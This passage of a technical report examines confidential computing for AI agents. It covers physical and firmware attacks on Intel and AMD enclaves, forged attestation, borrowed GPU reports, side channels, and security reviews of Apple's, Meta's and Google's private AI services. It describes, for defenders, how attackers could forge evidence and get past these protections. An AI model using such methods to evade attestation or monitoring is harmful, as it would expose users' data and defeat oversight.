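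A2A version 1.0 lets an agent pause mid-task and send a request for authorisation back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it, so the insurer and its partners have to define these. For the scan, a signed permission could name the patient, the file and the claim, and expire after an hour. The laboratory's server would check the permission with ordinary code and send only the named file, whatever the agents in between had asked for.

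## How have these protections been broken, and what does attestation still show?

Attestation is reliable only if nobody can copy its signing key out of the processor. In October 2025, researchers announced that they had copied one from a fully updated Intel server, using less than $1,000 of equipment. In 2026, others broke AMD's protection with software alone. Attestation is still useful, but the insurer needs to know who can now fake it.

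### Devices on the memory bus

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, connected by wires called the memory bus. With SEV-SNP or TDX, the processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, where it can record or interfere with the traffic.

Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) points out that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The attack itself takes three minutes by his account and about 15 by another.

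TEE.fail followed two attacks on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap records encrypted traffic. Battering RAM redirects it, so an attacker can corrupt protected memory or restore its old contents, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the device costs less than 50 euros. Battering RAM also defeats the firmware defences that chip makers issued against BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

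The most recent of these devices, DDRop, discards chosen writes to memory. If it discards the write that records a payment, the claims agent may pay the claim again, as in the replay attack on plain SEV. SEV-SNP's reverse map table stops the replay attack, but it can't detect that a write never reached the memory module. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the device runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install.

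| Attack | Published | Memory | What the device does | Reported cost | Affected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
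| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | "Low-cost" | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Intel's 2025 notice about the *TEE.fail* attack covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Google's H100 machines, the best choice on GKE for the claims agent, use fourth-generation Xeons.

### Why deterministic encryption matters

These server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't read the ciphertext but can see when it repeats.

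Suppose the claims agent stores each decision at a fixed address, as 1 for "pay" or 0 for "refuse". The attacker submits a genuine claim, sees the agent pay it, and notes that the ciphertext at that address was 7F3A. Whenever 7F3A appears there again, the attacker knows the agent has decided to pay another claim.

TEE.fail applies the same idea to cryptographic keys. To create a digital signature, a program looks up values in a small table, and the secret key determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation by recognising the encrypted table entries.

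Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest server processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't protect against a device on the bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine with Ciphertext Hiding enabled, even though the signing code was constant-time, meaning that its running time didn't depend on the key.

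Intel's earlier SGX processors for PCs had stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel used weaker encryption in the server versions so that they could protect up to a terabyte. The server versions also lack freshness, the assurance that memory contains the latest data written to it, and DDRop exploits that gap.

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

Intel's SGX and TDX attestation both rely on a provisioning key. Intel certifies this key, which in turn certifies the keys that sign quotes. With a stolen provisioning key, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer.

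The insurer's key server would accept such a report. The signature is valid, the certificates lead to Intel, and the nonce is correct because the thief signs a new report for each request. The thief can also copy the approved measurements and state an acceptable firmware version. The key server then encrypts the payment credential with the thief's public key. Tying the evidence to the connection, the remedy for relay attacks on attested TLS, doesn't help because the thief is at the other end.

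If the key server accepts every genuine Intel chip, the thief can use a second-hand server in a garage without going near the insurer's. That policy is only as secure as the chip with the weakest physical protection.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, describes two forgeries. Researchers used WireTap to join the test network of Secret, a privacy-focused blockchain, and received the secret seed that the network's encryption depends on. With TEE.fail, they forged a TDX quote that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. A real verifier should still reject nonsensical measurements, but an attacker with a stolen key would put the approved measurements in the forged quote.

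### How an attacker can borrow a GPU's report

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA doesn't bind a GPU's attestation report to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can therefore use a report from a protected GPU in another machine. A nonce doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can pass it on to the protected GPU.

The CPU's evidence normally prevents an attacker from using another computer's GPU report, but Chuang and colleagues forged that evidence. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report from a different computer while running a language model chat program without any TEE protection. In the insurer's case, an attacker could read the medical files on their own machine even though both reports had passed.

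### Flaws that need no physical access

An intruder who has taken over a hypervisor can't attach a device to the memory bus, but may be able to exploit a bug in the chip's firmware. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe four sets of such bugs in 2026.

| Date | Technology | What someone who controls the host might do | Google's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Intel TDX | Obtain protected data, gain privileges or crash the machine | High |
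| 14 April | AMD SEV-SNP | Write into a protected machine's memory | Medium |
| 14 April | AMD SEV-SNP | Change startup settings and memory routing, exposing data to theft and tampering | Medium |
| 11 August | Intel TDX | Bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory | High |

The August bulletin is the most serious for the claims agent because it affects every Google machine with TDX. Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* feed lists nine vulnerabilities under it. Google had already updated its servers, and only customers who received a direct advisory needed to act.

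*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws that Google engineers found while examining version 1.5 of the TDX software with Intel. The worst was in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. According to CRN, a trade publication, the flaw would have let an untrusted operator defeat TDX completely. It's encouraging that a cloud provider looked for flaws its own staff could have exploited, although the severity of this one is a concern.

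In January, researchers announced StackWarp, a software attack on AMD's protection that corrupts a protected machine's execution without decrypting its memory. They said attackers could use it to steal keys and passwords, but AMD rated it low severity, SecurityWeek reported.

The most damaging attack came in September. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can redirect the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's startup checks pass, but critical memory protections remain uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory, or forge valid attestation reports. Mior gives an attacker on AMD hardware much of what TEE.fail gives on Intel hardware, but does not require physical access to the server.

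*SKYFALL*, which followed in November, lets privileged software recover data that a protected machine has left in the processor's cache. It exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for an older attack. Both attacks expose data, but only Mior also lets the attacker change memory and forge reports (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). Google's feed contained no bulletin about Mior by 28 October, so an insurer with SEV-SNP machines at Google should ask the company whether they are affected.

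A TEE can also run approved software that trusts parties it shouldn't. In October, Google learned that someone had compromised the private keys of eight certificate authorities because eMudhra, the company that runs them, had generated the keys with poor random numbers. An attacker could use these keys to forge a website's certificate. Google listed Confidential Space among the affected products but saw no evidence of attacks on its customers. If the claims agent's image still trusts these authorities, an attacker could pose as a hospital, and the agent's measurements would still be correct. To remove them, the insurer has to build a new image and withdraw the old reference value.

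### What a host can learn without breaking in

Even if all the encryption holds, the host can observe timing, traffic and memory use. Gu and colleagues found a coarse timing leak on the H100, where transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. They also found that the signals reporting that the GPU has erased old data are unprotected, so a malicious host could tamper with them. None of this exposed a prompt. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining metadata and disguising the timing.

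The CPU leaks information too. SNPeek is an open-source toolkit that records side channels on SEV-SNP machines and uses machine learning to estimate how much they reveal. In its *SNPeek* notice, AMD classes the toolkit's techniques as already known. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD says another group of leaks is out of scope and advises developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

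That advice works for a short piece of cryptographic code, but it is hard to follow for a language model. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, so the memory it reads depends on the medical file. Longer files also take longer to process. If the agent sends its reply to the claims handler one word at a time, an observer can estimate the length of each word from the size of its encrypted packet.

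The insurer can reduce these leaks by padding messages to a few fixed sizes and sending each reply as a whole. The claims handler then waits longer for the first word, which hardly matters for a claim decision. Padding doesn't hide which hospital the agent contacts or that it has called the payment system.

### Are physical attacks the vendors' problem?

Intel and AMD say that attacks with an interposer are outside their threat models. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper in which it said that its server memory encryption provides no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. It therefore didn't issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD likewise plans no mitigations for an attack that requires access to the motherboard. However, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notice, AMD released fixes in December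 2025 for another physical attack that it considered out of scope.

Schneier replies that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. The vendors' technical papers support the vendors' position, but many customers do buy the technology for the protection Schneier describes. How much this difference matters depends on where the server is.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a large cloud's data centre. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google. An insider would have to bring in the device, install it on the right server and remove it without a colleague noticing. A software attack would be less conspicuous. The host gives each new virtual machine a set of hardware tables that can contain code, and the machine's kernel runs that code. According to the essay, Google publishes no signed reference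 values for these tables, so a malicious insider could use them to break into the virtual machine.

The essay also raises the possibility of secret government orders, and notes that the US issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer, but they don't order a company to tamper with a server, so the number isn't good evidence of this risk. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that the technology is meant to make forced disclosure of customer data technically too expensive. That is a more modest and realistic aim than removing the cloud company from the trusted computing base.

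The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is a bigger problem at a small hosting company, where one technician may have the key to the server room and work alone at night, long enough for a 15-minute attack. The host may be honest and careful, but the attestation report contains no evidence of that. The insurer would have to inspect the building or rely on an auditor who has.

**The operator may be the suspected adversary.** Suppose the software firm that wrote the claims agent also runs it on its own servers, and the insurer fears the firm will copy the medical files. The firm can attach whatever it likes to its own hardware, so the exclusion of physical attacks removes the protection the insurer wanted. This problem is extreme for blockchain networks that let strangers run their servers. According to the essay, every such network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already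 had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

### What a valid report is still evidence of

A report that passes all the checks is strong evidence against people who can't touch a server or exploit an unpatched flaw.

| Whom the insurer suspects | How much a valid report helps |
|---|---|
| Its own employee, who may have started the wrong build | A lot |
| An intruder in the hypervisor of an updated server | A lot, unless the intruder knows an unpublished flaw |
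| An intruder in the hypervisor of a server with old firmware | Little, unless the policy requires the fixed version |
| A technician with access to the server | Little |
| A stranger who has extracted a key from another server | Little, unless the policy limits which chips may pass |
| The company that owns the server | Little, if the company is willing to attack its own hardware |

An insurer that rents from a large cloud worries mostly about the first two, so attestation is still worth having. The insurer can deal with the stranger by changing its policy, but no policy can rule out a dishonest owner.

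### Proving where a machine is

One way to exclude the stranger's server is to require proof that a machine belongs to a known data centre. Intel's version, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, works as follows:

1. When the cloud provider installs a server, the server generates an identifier.
2. The provider signs a statement that the machine with this identifier is part of its fleet.
3. The hardware includes the identifier in every attestation quote.
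4. The insurer's verifier checks that the quote and the provider's statement contain the same identifier.

A server in somebody's garage has no such statement. But *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, points out that if a dishonest employee takes an endorsed server out of the building, the server will keep passing the check until the statement expires or the provider updates its inventory. Intel's method also doesn't check the hypervisor. Flashbots, where both researchers work, has a design that checks the hypervisor using evidence from a separate security chip, but it requires deeper changes to the host.

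Availability is another obstacle. According to the Ritual employee's essay, tools for Intel's method hadn't shipped and AMD had announced no equivalent. AWS and Microsoft already sign evidence that a machine is theirs, but Google didn't do so for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that sends people to verify servers in person, doesn't need the provider's signature, but checking every processor this way doesn't scale. Until better tools are available, the insurer can fall back on a list of approved chips.

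### Firmware versions and revocation

Requiring a minimum firmware version excludes machines with known flaws. When Google disclosed a flaw in AMD's processors in February 2025, it told SEV-SNP customers to look for at least bootloader version 4, firmware version 24 and microcode version 219 in the attestation report. Its four bulletins in 2026 refer customers to Intel's and AMD's advisories instead of giving version numbers. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists minimum microcode versions. The insurer has to raise its minimums after each new advisory, and has no protection from a flaw until there is a fix. A minimum version does not stop TEE.fail either, since the researchers extracted their key from a server that Intel rated fully up to date.

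Once a stolen key's certificate is revoked, verifiers that check for revoked certificates can reject it. But someone must first discover the theft, which a thief who wants to keep using the key has good reason to hide. The owner of an Intel server can also reset it, which gives it a new identifier and invalidates old ownership statements. Intel could hardly revoke every processor vulnerable to TEE.fail, because that would cut off most of the servers that use TDX.

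### More than one verifier

Asking several independent verifiers protects the insurer from one that is dishonest or hacked. It doesn't protect against a forged quote, because they all check the same signature against the same Intel certificate and wrongly accept it.

Using different hardware is more effective, at least for integrity. The insurer could run the agent's payment checks on an Intel machine and an AMD machine in different data centres, and require both to sign each payment. The two models might word their replies differently, so the insurer should compare only the amount and payee. An attacker would then have to break both machines to change a payment.

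A second machine weakens confidentiality, as does running an audit of secret weights on several makers' hardware. The insurer should therefore send the second machine only what it needs to check the payment.

### New memory encryption

The most direct remedy is to make the ciphertext change even when the data doesn't, and to have the processor detect old data. This is difficult to do for a terabyte of memory without slowing the server too much, and Chuang and colleagues say it needs more research.

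Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, and says it provides additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode probably wouldn't detect DDRop, because when a write disappears, the old data still matches its old check value. Intel doesn't list the fourth-generation Xeons in Google's H100 machines as supporting this mode.

Some researchers want to replace the stored signing key with one that a chip regenerates from tiny physical variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. One such project is planned to take four years. Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption of current processors through a microcode update, so servers that use them will remain open to attacks on the memory bus for as long as they are in service.

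## Which AI services already let outsiders check what runs?

Companies have built AI services on attested hardware despite these attacks. Apple, Meta and Google each run one for private data from people's phones, and a few smaller companies sell attested access to open-weight models. The services differ most in who checks the evidence. An iPhone checks it before sending a request, while a Pixel phone relies on a check by Google's own servers.

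### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) put the number of users in the hundreds of millions in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and found that the device proofreads text locally but sends emails to PCC to be summarised. It doesn't show users where a request is processed, and it has no setting to keep every request local.

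A request to PCC goes roughly like this:

1. The device proves to Apple's identity service that it may use PCC. The service signs a long-lived token without seeing it, a technique called a blind signature, so Apple can't later connect the token to the user.
2. The device trades this token for a batch of one-time tokens. It does so through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
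3. The device receives attestation evidence from PCC servers and compares their measurements with a public transparency log of PCC releases.
4. It encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key for only those servers whose measurements match a release in the log.
5. It sends everything through the relay, with a one-time token attached.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, replies and deletes the request.

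Step 4, which Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes, provides most of the protection. A server running unlisted software receives only ciphertext, so an Apple employee who wanted to record prompts would first have to publish the software that records them. But the deletion in step 6 depends on what the software does. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget a request, so somebody has to inspect the software.

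### What Apple publishes, and what researchers found in it

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build (quoted in Willison, 2024). It also supplies a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the software needs only minor changes to run this way, and researchers can use the same tools to download each release and check that the transparency log is consistent. SecurityWeek reported that Apple has released source code for some components, including the one that checks attestations and one that filters user data out of logs.

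Most of the code is available only in compiled form, without the internal names that would make it easier to read. The builds aren't reproducible either, so outsiders can't confirm that the published source produces the published binaries.

Inspection has already turned up a serious flaw. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how a researcher at Sentry Security attacked darwin-init, the first program to run on a PCC server. The program unpacks software packages with full administrative rights, but it didn't properly check the file names inside some archives, so a crafted archive could write files outside its own folder. The researcher used this to plant a settings file for the logging component whose source Apple had released. The component then sent its records to an outside computer, showing, among other things, which app had made a request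 and how long the prompt was.

The planted file didn't show up in the attestation evidence because PCC measured the approved software but not the files on the writable part of the disk, so a modified server looked the same as a clean one. Apple paid the researcher $150,000 and fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3. The researcher had tested the flaw only in the research environment, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) limits it to attackers in a "privileged network position". The finding is still a good argument for publishing binaries, because without them the researcher would have had nothing to test.

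Dittmar and colleagues looked at the tokens instead. They changed the tokens stored on their own devices and watched what the live service accepted.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replaced the whole long-lived token with zeros | PCC refused the request |
| Replaced only that token's signature with zeros | PCC accepted it, although the published source code includes a signature check |
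| Combined one Mac's long-lived token with another's one-time tokens | PCC accepted it, although Apple's documentation says the server checks that they belong together |
| Used a one-time token again | It worked between two and five times |
| Used expired one-time tokens | PCC refused the request |

None of this lets anyone read another person's prompt. An abuser might get some extra requests, or later evade a block on their token. The researchers also found that each one-time token contains a value that can link it to the long-lived token, and so link a user's requests to each other. Only the server that processes the request receives everything needed to do this. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks. The result in the second row is more worrying because the service didn't do what its published source code does, apparently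 because Apple hadn't turned on the existing check.

The model is harder to examine than the software around it because Apple doesn't publish the weights that PCC uses. To check whether the model had changed, Dittmar and colleagues could only repeat some of their prompts between December 2025 and early March 2026. The results stayed the same, which suggests that Apple hadn't changed it.

### PCC on Google's machines

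In June 2026 Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centres for the first time. Apple and Google had built a new generation of Apple's models using technology from Google's Gemini, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use" among the tasks sent to Google Cloud. NVIDIA confirmed that PCC was using its confidential GPUs. PCC users may therefore depend on Google's and NVIDIA's products as well as Apple's.

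| | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Apple | Intel, with TDX |
| AI chip | Apple | NVIDIA Blackwell, in confidential mode |
| Hardware that anchors a secure startup | Apple's Secure Enclave | Google's Titan chip, among others |
| Owner of the building | Apple | Google |
| PCC software | Apple | Apple |
| Software on the host | Apple | An open-source stack by Apple and Google |
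| Who approves the software that devices accept | Apple | Apple |

Running PCC on Google Cloud seems to add to the companies users must trust, but it also answers an earlier objection. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". On Google Cloud, Apple isn't the only company vouching for the machine. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires evidence that rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. It also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet.

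These two measures are a good defence against the TEE.fail attack. Someone who extracted an Intel key from a second-hand server could forge the TDX evidence, but they would still lack the second vendor's signature, and their server wouldn't be in the ledger. The measures help less if the attacker is Google. It makes the Titan chip and owns the data centre, so it already controls one likely root of trust and could put a device on the memory bus to attack the other. Many people at a company with a lot to lose would have to cooperate in such an attack, but the design doesn't make it impossible.

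Confidential computing normally treats the hypervisor as hostile and leaves it out of the trusted computing base. Apple instead includes the host's software and requires evidence about it too, because a hostile host can learn things through side channels even if it can't read memory. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that the companies made the host stack open source so that outsiders could inspect it. AWS doesn't give customers a comparable measurement of the host.

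PCC's software also has a separate process read incoming network data first, and it restarts the shared inference software often, so an intruder who exploited a bug in that software wouldn't keep control for long. It keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. This should make the keys hard to steal, and the relay attacks on attested TLS usually need a stolen key.

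Apple announced these protections before they were complete and planned to phase them in fully over a summer preview. It also promised an updated security guide and access to live servers for researchers later in 2026. Until a researcher has used that access, the main evidence for the claims about the Google Cloud version is Apple's and Google's own descriptions.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages, which Meta otherwise can't read. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 115-person-day review that NCC Group did for Meta before the launch. When a user taps a button, the app sends the messages through a relay run by Fastly to a confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP. This machine passes them to a second one, where Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters writes the summary on an NVIDIA H100.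 A third machine checks the summary against Meta's standards.

Private Processing goes further than PCC in identifying the model. Cloudflare signs hashes of the virtual machine image, the application, the model and the system prompts, and the client checks all of them. If Meta added an instruction to the system prompt, its hash would change. But ordinary users can't read the prompt, and they can learn little about it from the hash. Meta planned to publish the images to anyone who accepts its terms, and to show the model and prompts only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

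Bakos Lang and colleagues also found Meta's talk of transparency "slightly misleading". Meta's documents referred to inclusion proofs, which normally show that an entry is in an append-only log, but the reviewers found only signed files on Cloudflare's server. Cloudflare and Fastly work under contract to Meta and have no obligations to WhatsApp's users, so their main reason not to collude with Meta is the damage to their reputations if they were caught.

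The review produced 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. One of the fixed flaws would have let an attacker keep using an old image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. Another would have let Meta identify chosen users' requests by giving those users a special encryption key.

Two of the review's reassurances now look weaker. The reviewers considered physical attacks improbable as long as the app checked that the chips belonged to Meta. Two months later, the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys from SEV-SNP machines with cheap equipment. The check on the chips' identity would still exclude a stranger's server, but not a tampered one in Meta's own data centre. The review also said that each server creates one key pair at startup and uses it until it restarts, which could be a long time. A relay attacker could therefore use a stolen key for much longer than under Cocos AI's design, which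 created a new key for every connection. An outside attacker would also have to get past the outer layer of encryption, which only Meta's gateway can remove.

A second review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists 28 findings. According to one, the machines that run the models didn't verify NVIDIA's GPU attestation, so they could have sent messages to an unprotected GPU. According to another, the tokenizer might leak user data through the processor's cache. Trail of Bits also objected that the virtual machine image wasn't reproducible and that the transparency scheme depended on one central party being honest. Meta may have changed the system since the review.

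Meta's model has no tools, so Bakos Lang and colleagues didn't regard prompt injection as a serious risk. The worst likely result is a wrong summary, or one with a malicious link that the user would have to click. That reasoning wouldn't hold for an agent with a payment credential.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones. In its announcement, *Private AI Compute*, Google promised that the data would be accessible to the user and "no one else, not even Google". However, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from NCC Group, concludes that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose the data if it decided to.

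The phone relies on Google to check a server's attestation evidence. The phone's software contains a public key, and Google's internal key service holds the matching private key. The key service decrypts a request only for a server with a valid permit, which a central Google system called Borg Prime issues after checking the server's evidence. If Borg Prime gave a permit to a modified server, the phone would not detect the modification.

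The hardware also includes a part that only Google can vouch for. The servers that receive and route requests use AMD's SEV-SNP, but Gemini runs on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a hardened TPU platform that has no way to log in and has properties "comparable to a typical TEE".

Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger before it runs the programs. But a hash alone doesn't let an outsider inspect a program, and NCC Group's auditors needed access to Google's internal systems for their review. According to Anderson and colleagues, only Google and the auditors it admits can verify whether somebody has compromised the system. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

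The review had 11 findings, none rated above medium. One was that Google might identify a user by comparing when a phone made its initial handshake with when a request arrived, especially if few people were using the service. The review left out the SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps, so it doesn't cover the software that holds the public key.

Google designed Private AI Compute to protect against a rogue administrator, and it gives strong protection, but outsiders can't see the evidence of what it runs. Anderson and colleagues argue that nobody can do much better, because whoever builds an AI chip can always build in a leak. They are right about the chip, but that doesn't explain why the evidence is closed to outsiders. Apple also has to trust chip makers, and it still has the user's phone check each server against a public log.

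### Smaller services, and a design from Anthropic

The insurer can't buy any of these three services for its claims agent because they serve the companies' own apps. Dittmar and colleagues had to disable security features on a Mac to send PCC their own question.

The insurer could buy attested inference from Tinfoil, the company behind Modelwrap. Tinfoil's models are open-weight, so the insurer can check the attested root hash itself, which Apple's and Google's users cannot do. Tinfoil also publishes the code that checks the evidence, so the insurer could read, build and run it on its own computers.

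Phala's dstack is open-source software for running a customer's containers in a TEE, so a whole agent can run inside one. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* covered the trust boundaries, the attested TLS protocol and the recipes for building dstack's operating system. The recipes are public, so other auditors can work from them too. Researchers have since found flaws in attested TLS, so the insurer should ask how the current version ties its attestation evidence to the connection.

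Open code doesn't remove the risk of physical attacks, which is greater at a small provider than in Apple's or Google's data centres.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a research note on confidential inference, together with a longer report by the security firm Pattern Labs. They describe a design in which prompts stay encrypted until they reach a trusted virtual machine. The design aims to keep customers' data private and to make Anthropic's model weights harder to steal, though the latter doesn't directly benefit customers. Neither publication announced a service that gives Claude's users evidence they can check.

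### How the services compare

| Service | Hardware | Who checks the evidence | Public code | Can outsiders identify the model by hash? | Agents or tools inside | What outside reviews found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Apple chips; Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips at Google Cloud | The user's device | Binaries and some source | No, the weights are secret | Supports tool use, but keeps nothing between requests | Weak token checks; one flaw that attestation missed, now fixed |
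| Meta's Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | The WhatsApp app | System images, on Meta's terms | Yes, but only reviewers see the files | No | 21 findings before launch, 16 fixed; 28 in a second review |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP, Google TPUs | Google's servers | Hashes, and the source of some libraries | No | Inference only | 11 findings, none above medium |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs | The customer | Yes | Yes, anyone can recompute it | Mainly inference | Customers can repeat the hash check |
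| Phala's dstack | Intel TDX | The customer | Yes | If the customer includes the model in the measured application | Yes | zkSecurity reviewed the design and the system image |

Apple has proposed a scale for ranking such services, described in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), which reports on a talk by Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering. Level 0 is an ordinary cloud service, which protects data mainly by policy. Level 1 requires a sealed system with a measured startup, level 2 adds public verification and anonymous requests, and level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware. The scale suits Apple's own product, but the distinction between levels 1 and 2 is useful. At launch, Google's Private AI Compute made requests anonymous but lacked public verification, so it mainly reduced the risk from Google's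 own staff. PCC and Private Processing give outside researchers something to check, and Tinfoil and dstack extend that to customers.

### Who controls the app that checks?

Even with PCC and Private Processing, the company being checked also writes the software that does the checking. If Apple shipped a version of iOS that skipped the comparison with the log, or Meta shipped a WhatsApp that accepted any hash, the user would see no difference. Meta told NCC Group that it considers the WhatsApp app "publicly available" because anyone can download the compiled program. Bakos Lang and colleagues reply that verifying the app's behaviour would take significant work.

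Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that the Mac and the iPhone follow the PCC protocol, but they needed a Mac with its protections switched off and a special iPhone that Apple supplies to security researchers. Their result applies to iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5, and someone would have to repeat the check after each update. Ordinary users are protected because Apple and Meta send the same app to many people, any of whom might inspect its code. To cheat one user, a company would have to get a special version onto that person's phone.

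An insurer that uses Tinfoil or dstack can avoid this problem by building the checking program from source and updating it only after someone has read the changes. The insurer then has to maintain its own copy of the program.

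## Why are managed agent platforms not confidential by default?

A managed agent platform is a cloud service that runs customers' agents on the provider's infrastructure. The insurer could upload the claims agent's control code to one, and the provider would supply the machines, store the agent's memory and restart it after a failure. In December 2026 the platforms from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all isolated sessions and encrypted stored data, but their documentation didn't list attestation as a feature. The providers don't explain why in the documentation, so outsiders have to infer most of the reasons.

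### What the five platforms provide

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starts a separate microVM for each user session and destroys it when the session ends. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AWS encrypts all connections with TLS 1.2 or higher and stored data with keys it owns. According to AWS's *Data encryption*, customers can use their own keys for an agent's long-term memories and for gateways, which connect agents to tools. They can also use their own keys for the vault that holds an agent's credentials.

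Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, hosts agents in Agent Runtime and uses Code Execution to run agent-written code in sandboxes. Google Cloud's *Scale your agents* lists each service's security features, and confidential computing isn't among them. The list includes Access Transparency, which logs what Google's staff do with customers' data. It covers Agent Runtime but not Code Execution, where an agent might run a script on a medical file. For Gemini models, Google Cloud lists four controls, covering storage location, customer keys, network boundaries and staff access logs.

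Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service runs a customer's container on Microsoft's machines. These hosted agents were still in preview in April 2026, and each session gets what Microsoft calls a "hypervisor-isolated sandbox". The basic setup stores an agent's data with Microsoft and allows only Microsoft's keys. The standard setup stores the data in the customer's own Azure storage and lets the customer hold the keys.

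In *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Anthropic says that Claude Managed Agents runs the harness, the control code that calls the model, separately from the sandbox where tools run, and connects them through a log of every model call, tool call and result. hi120ki reports in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that each session has its own container. The security firm Pluto Security found that Anthropic isolates these containers with gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the operating system.

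OpenAI's Agents API is similarly divided, with OpenAI running the harness and storing the session while the tools run in a sandbox hosted by OpenAI or the customer. When OpenAI hosts the sandbox, each session has a separate workspace, though OpenAI doesn't specify the isolation technology on the page that describes these workspaces. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises AES-256 encryption for stored data and TLS 1.2 or higher for traffic.

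| Platform | Isolation | Who holds the keys by default | Can the customer hold keys? | Can the customer get attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | One microVM per session | AWS | Yes, for memories, gateways and credentials | The documentation does not offer it |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Managed runtime, with separate sandboxes for code | Google | Yes, for most services | The documentation does not offer it |
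| Foundry Agent Service | One hypervisor-isolated sandbox per session | Microsoft | Yes, in the standard setup | The documentation does not offer it |
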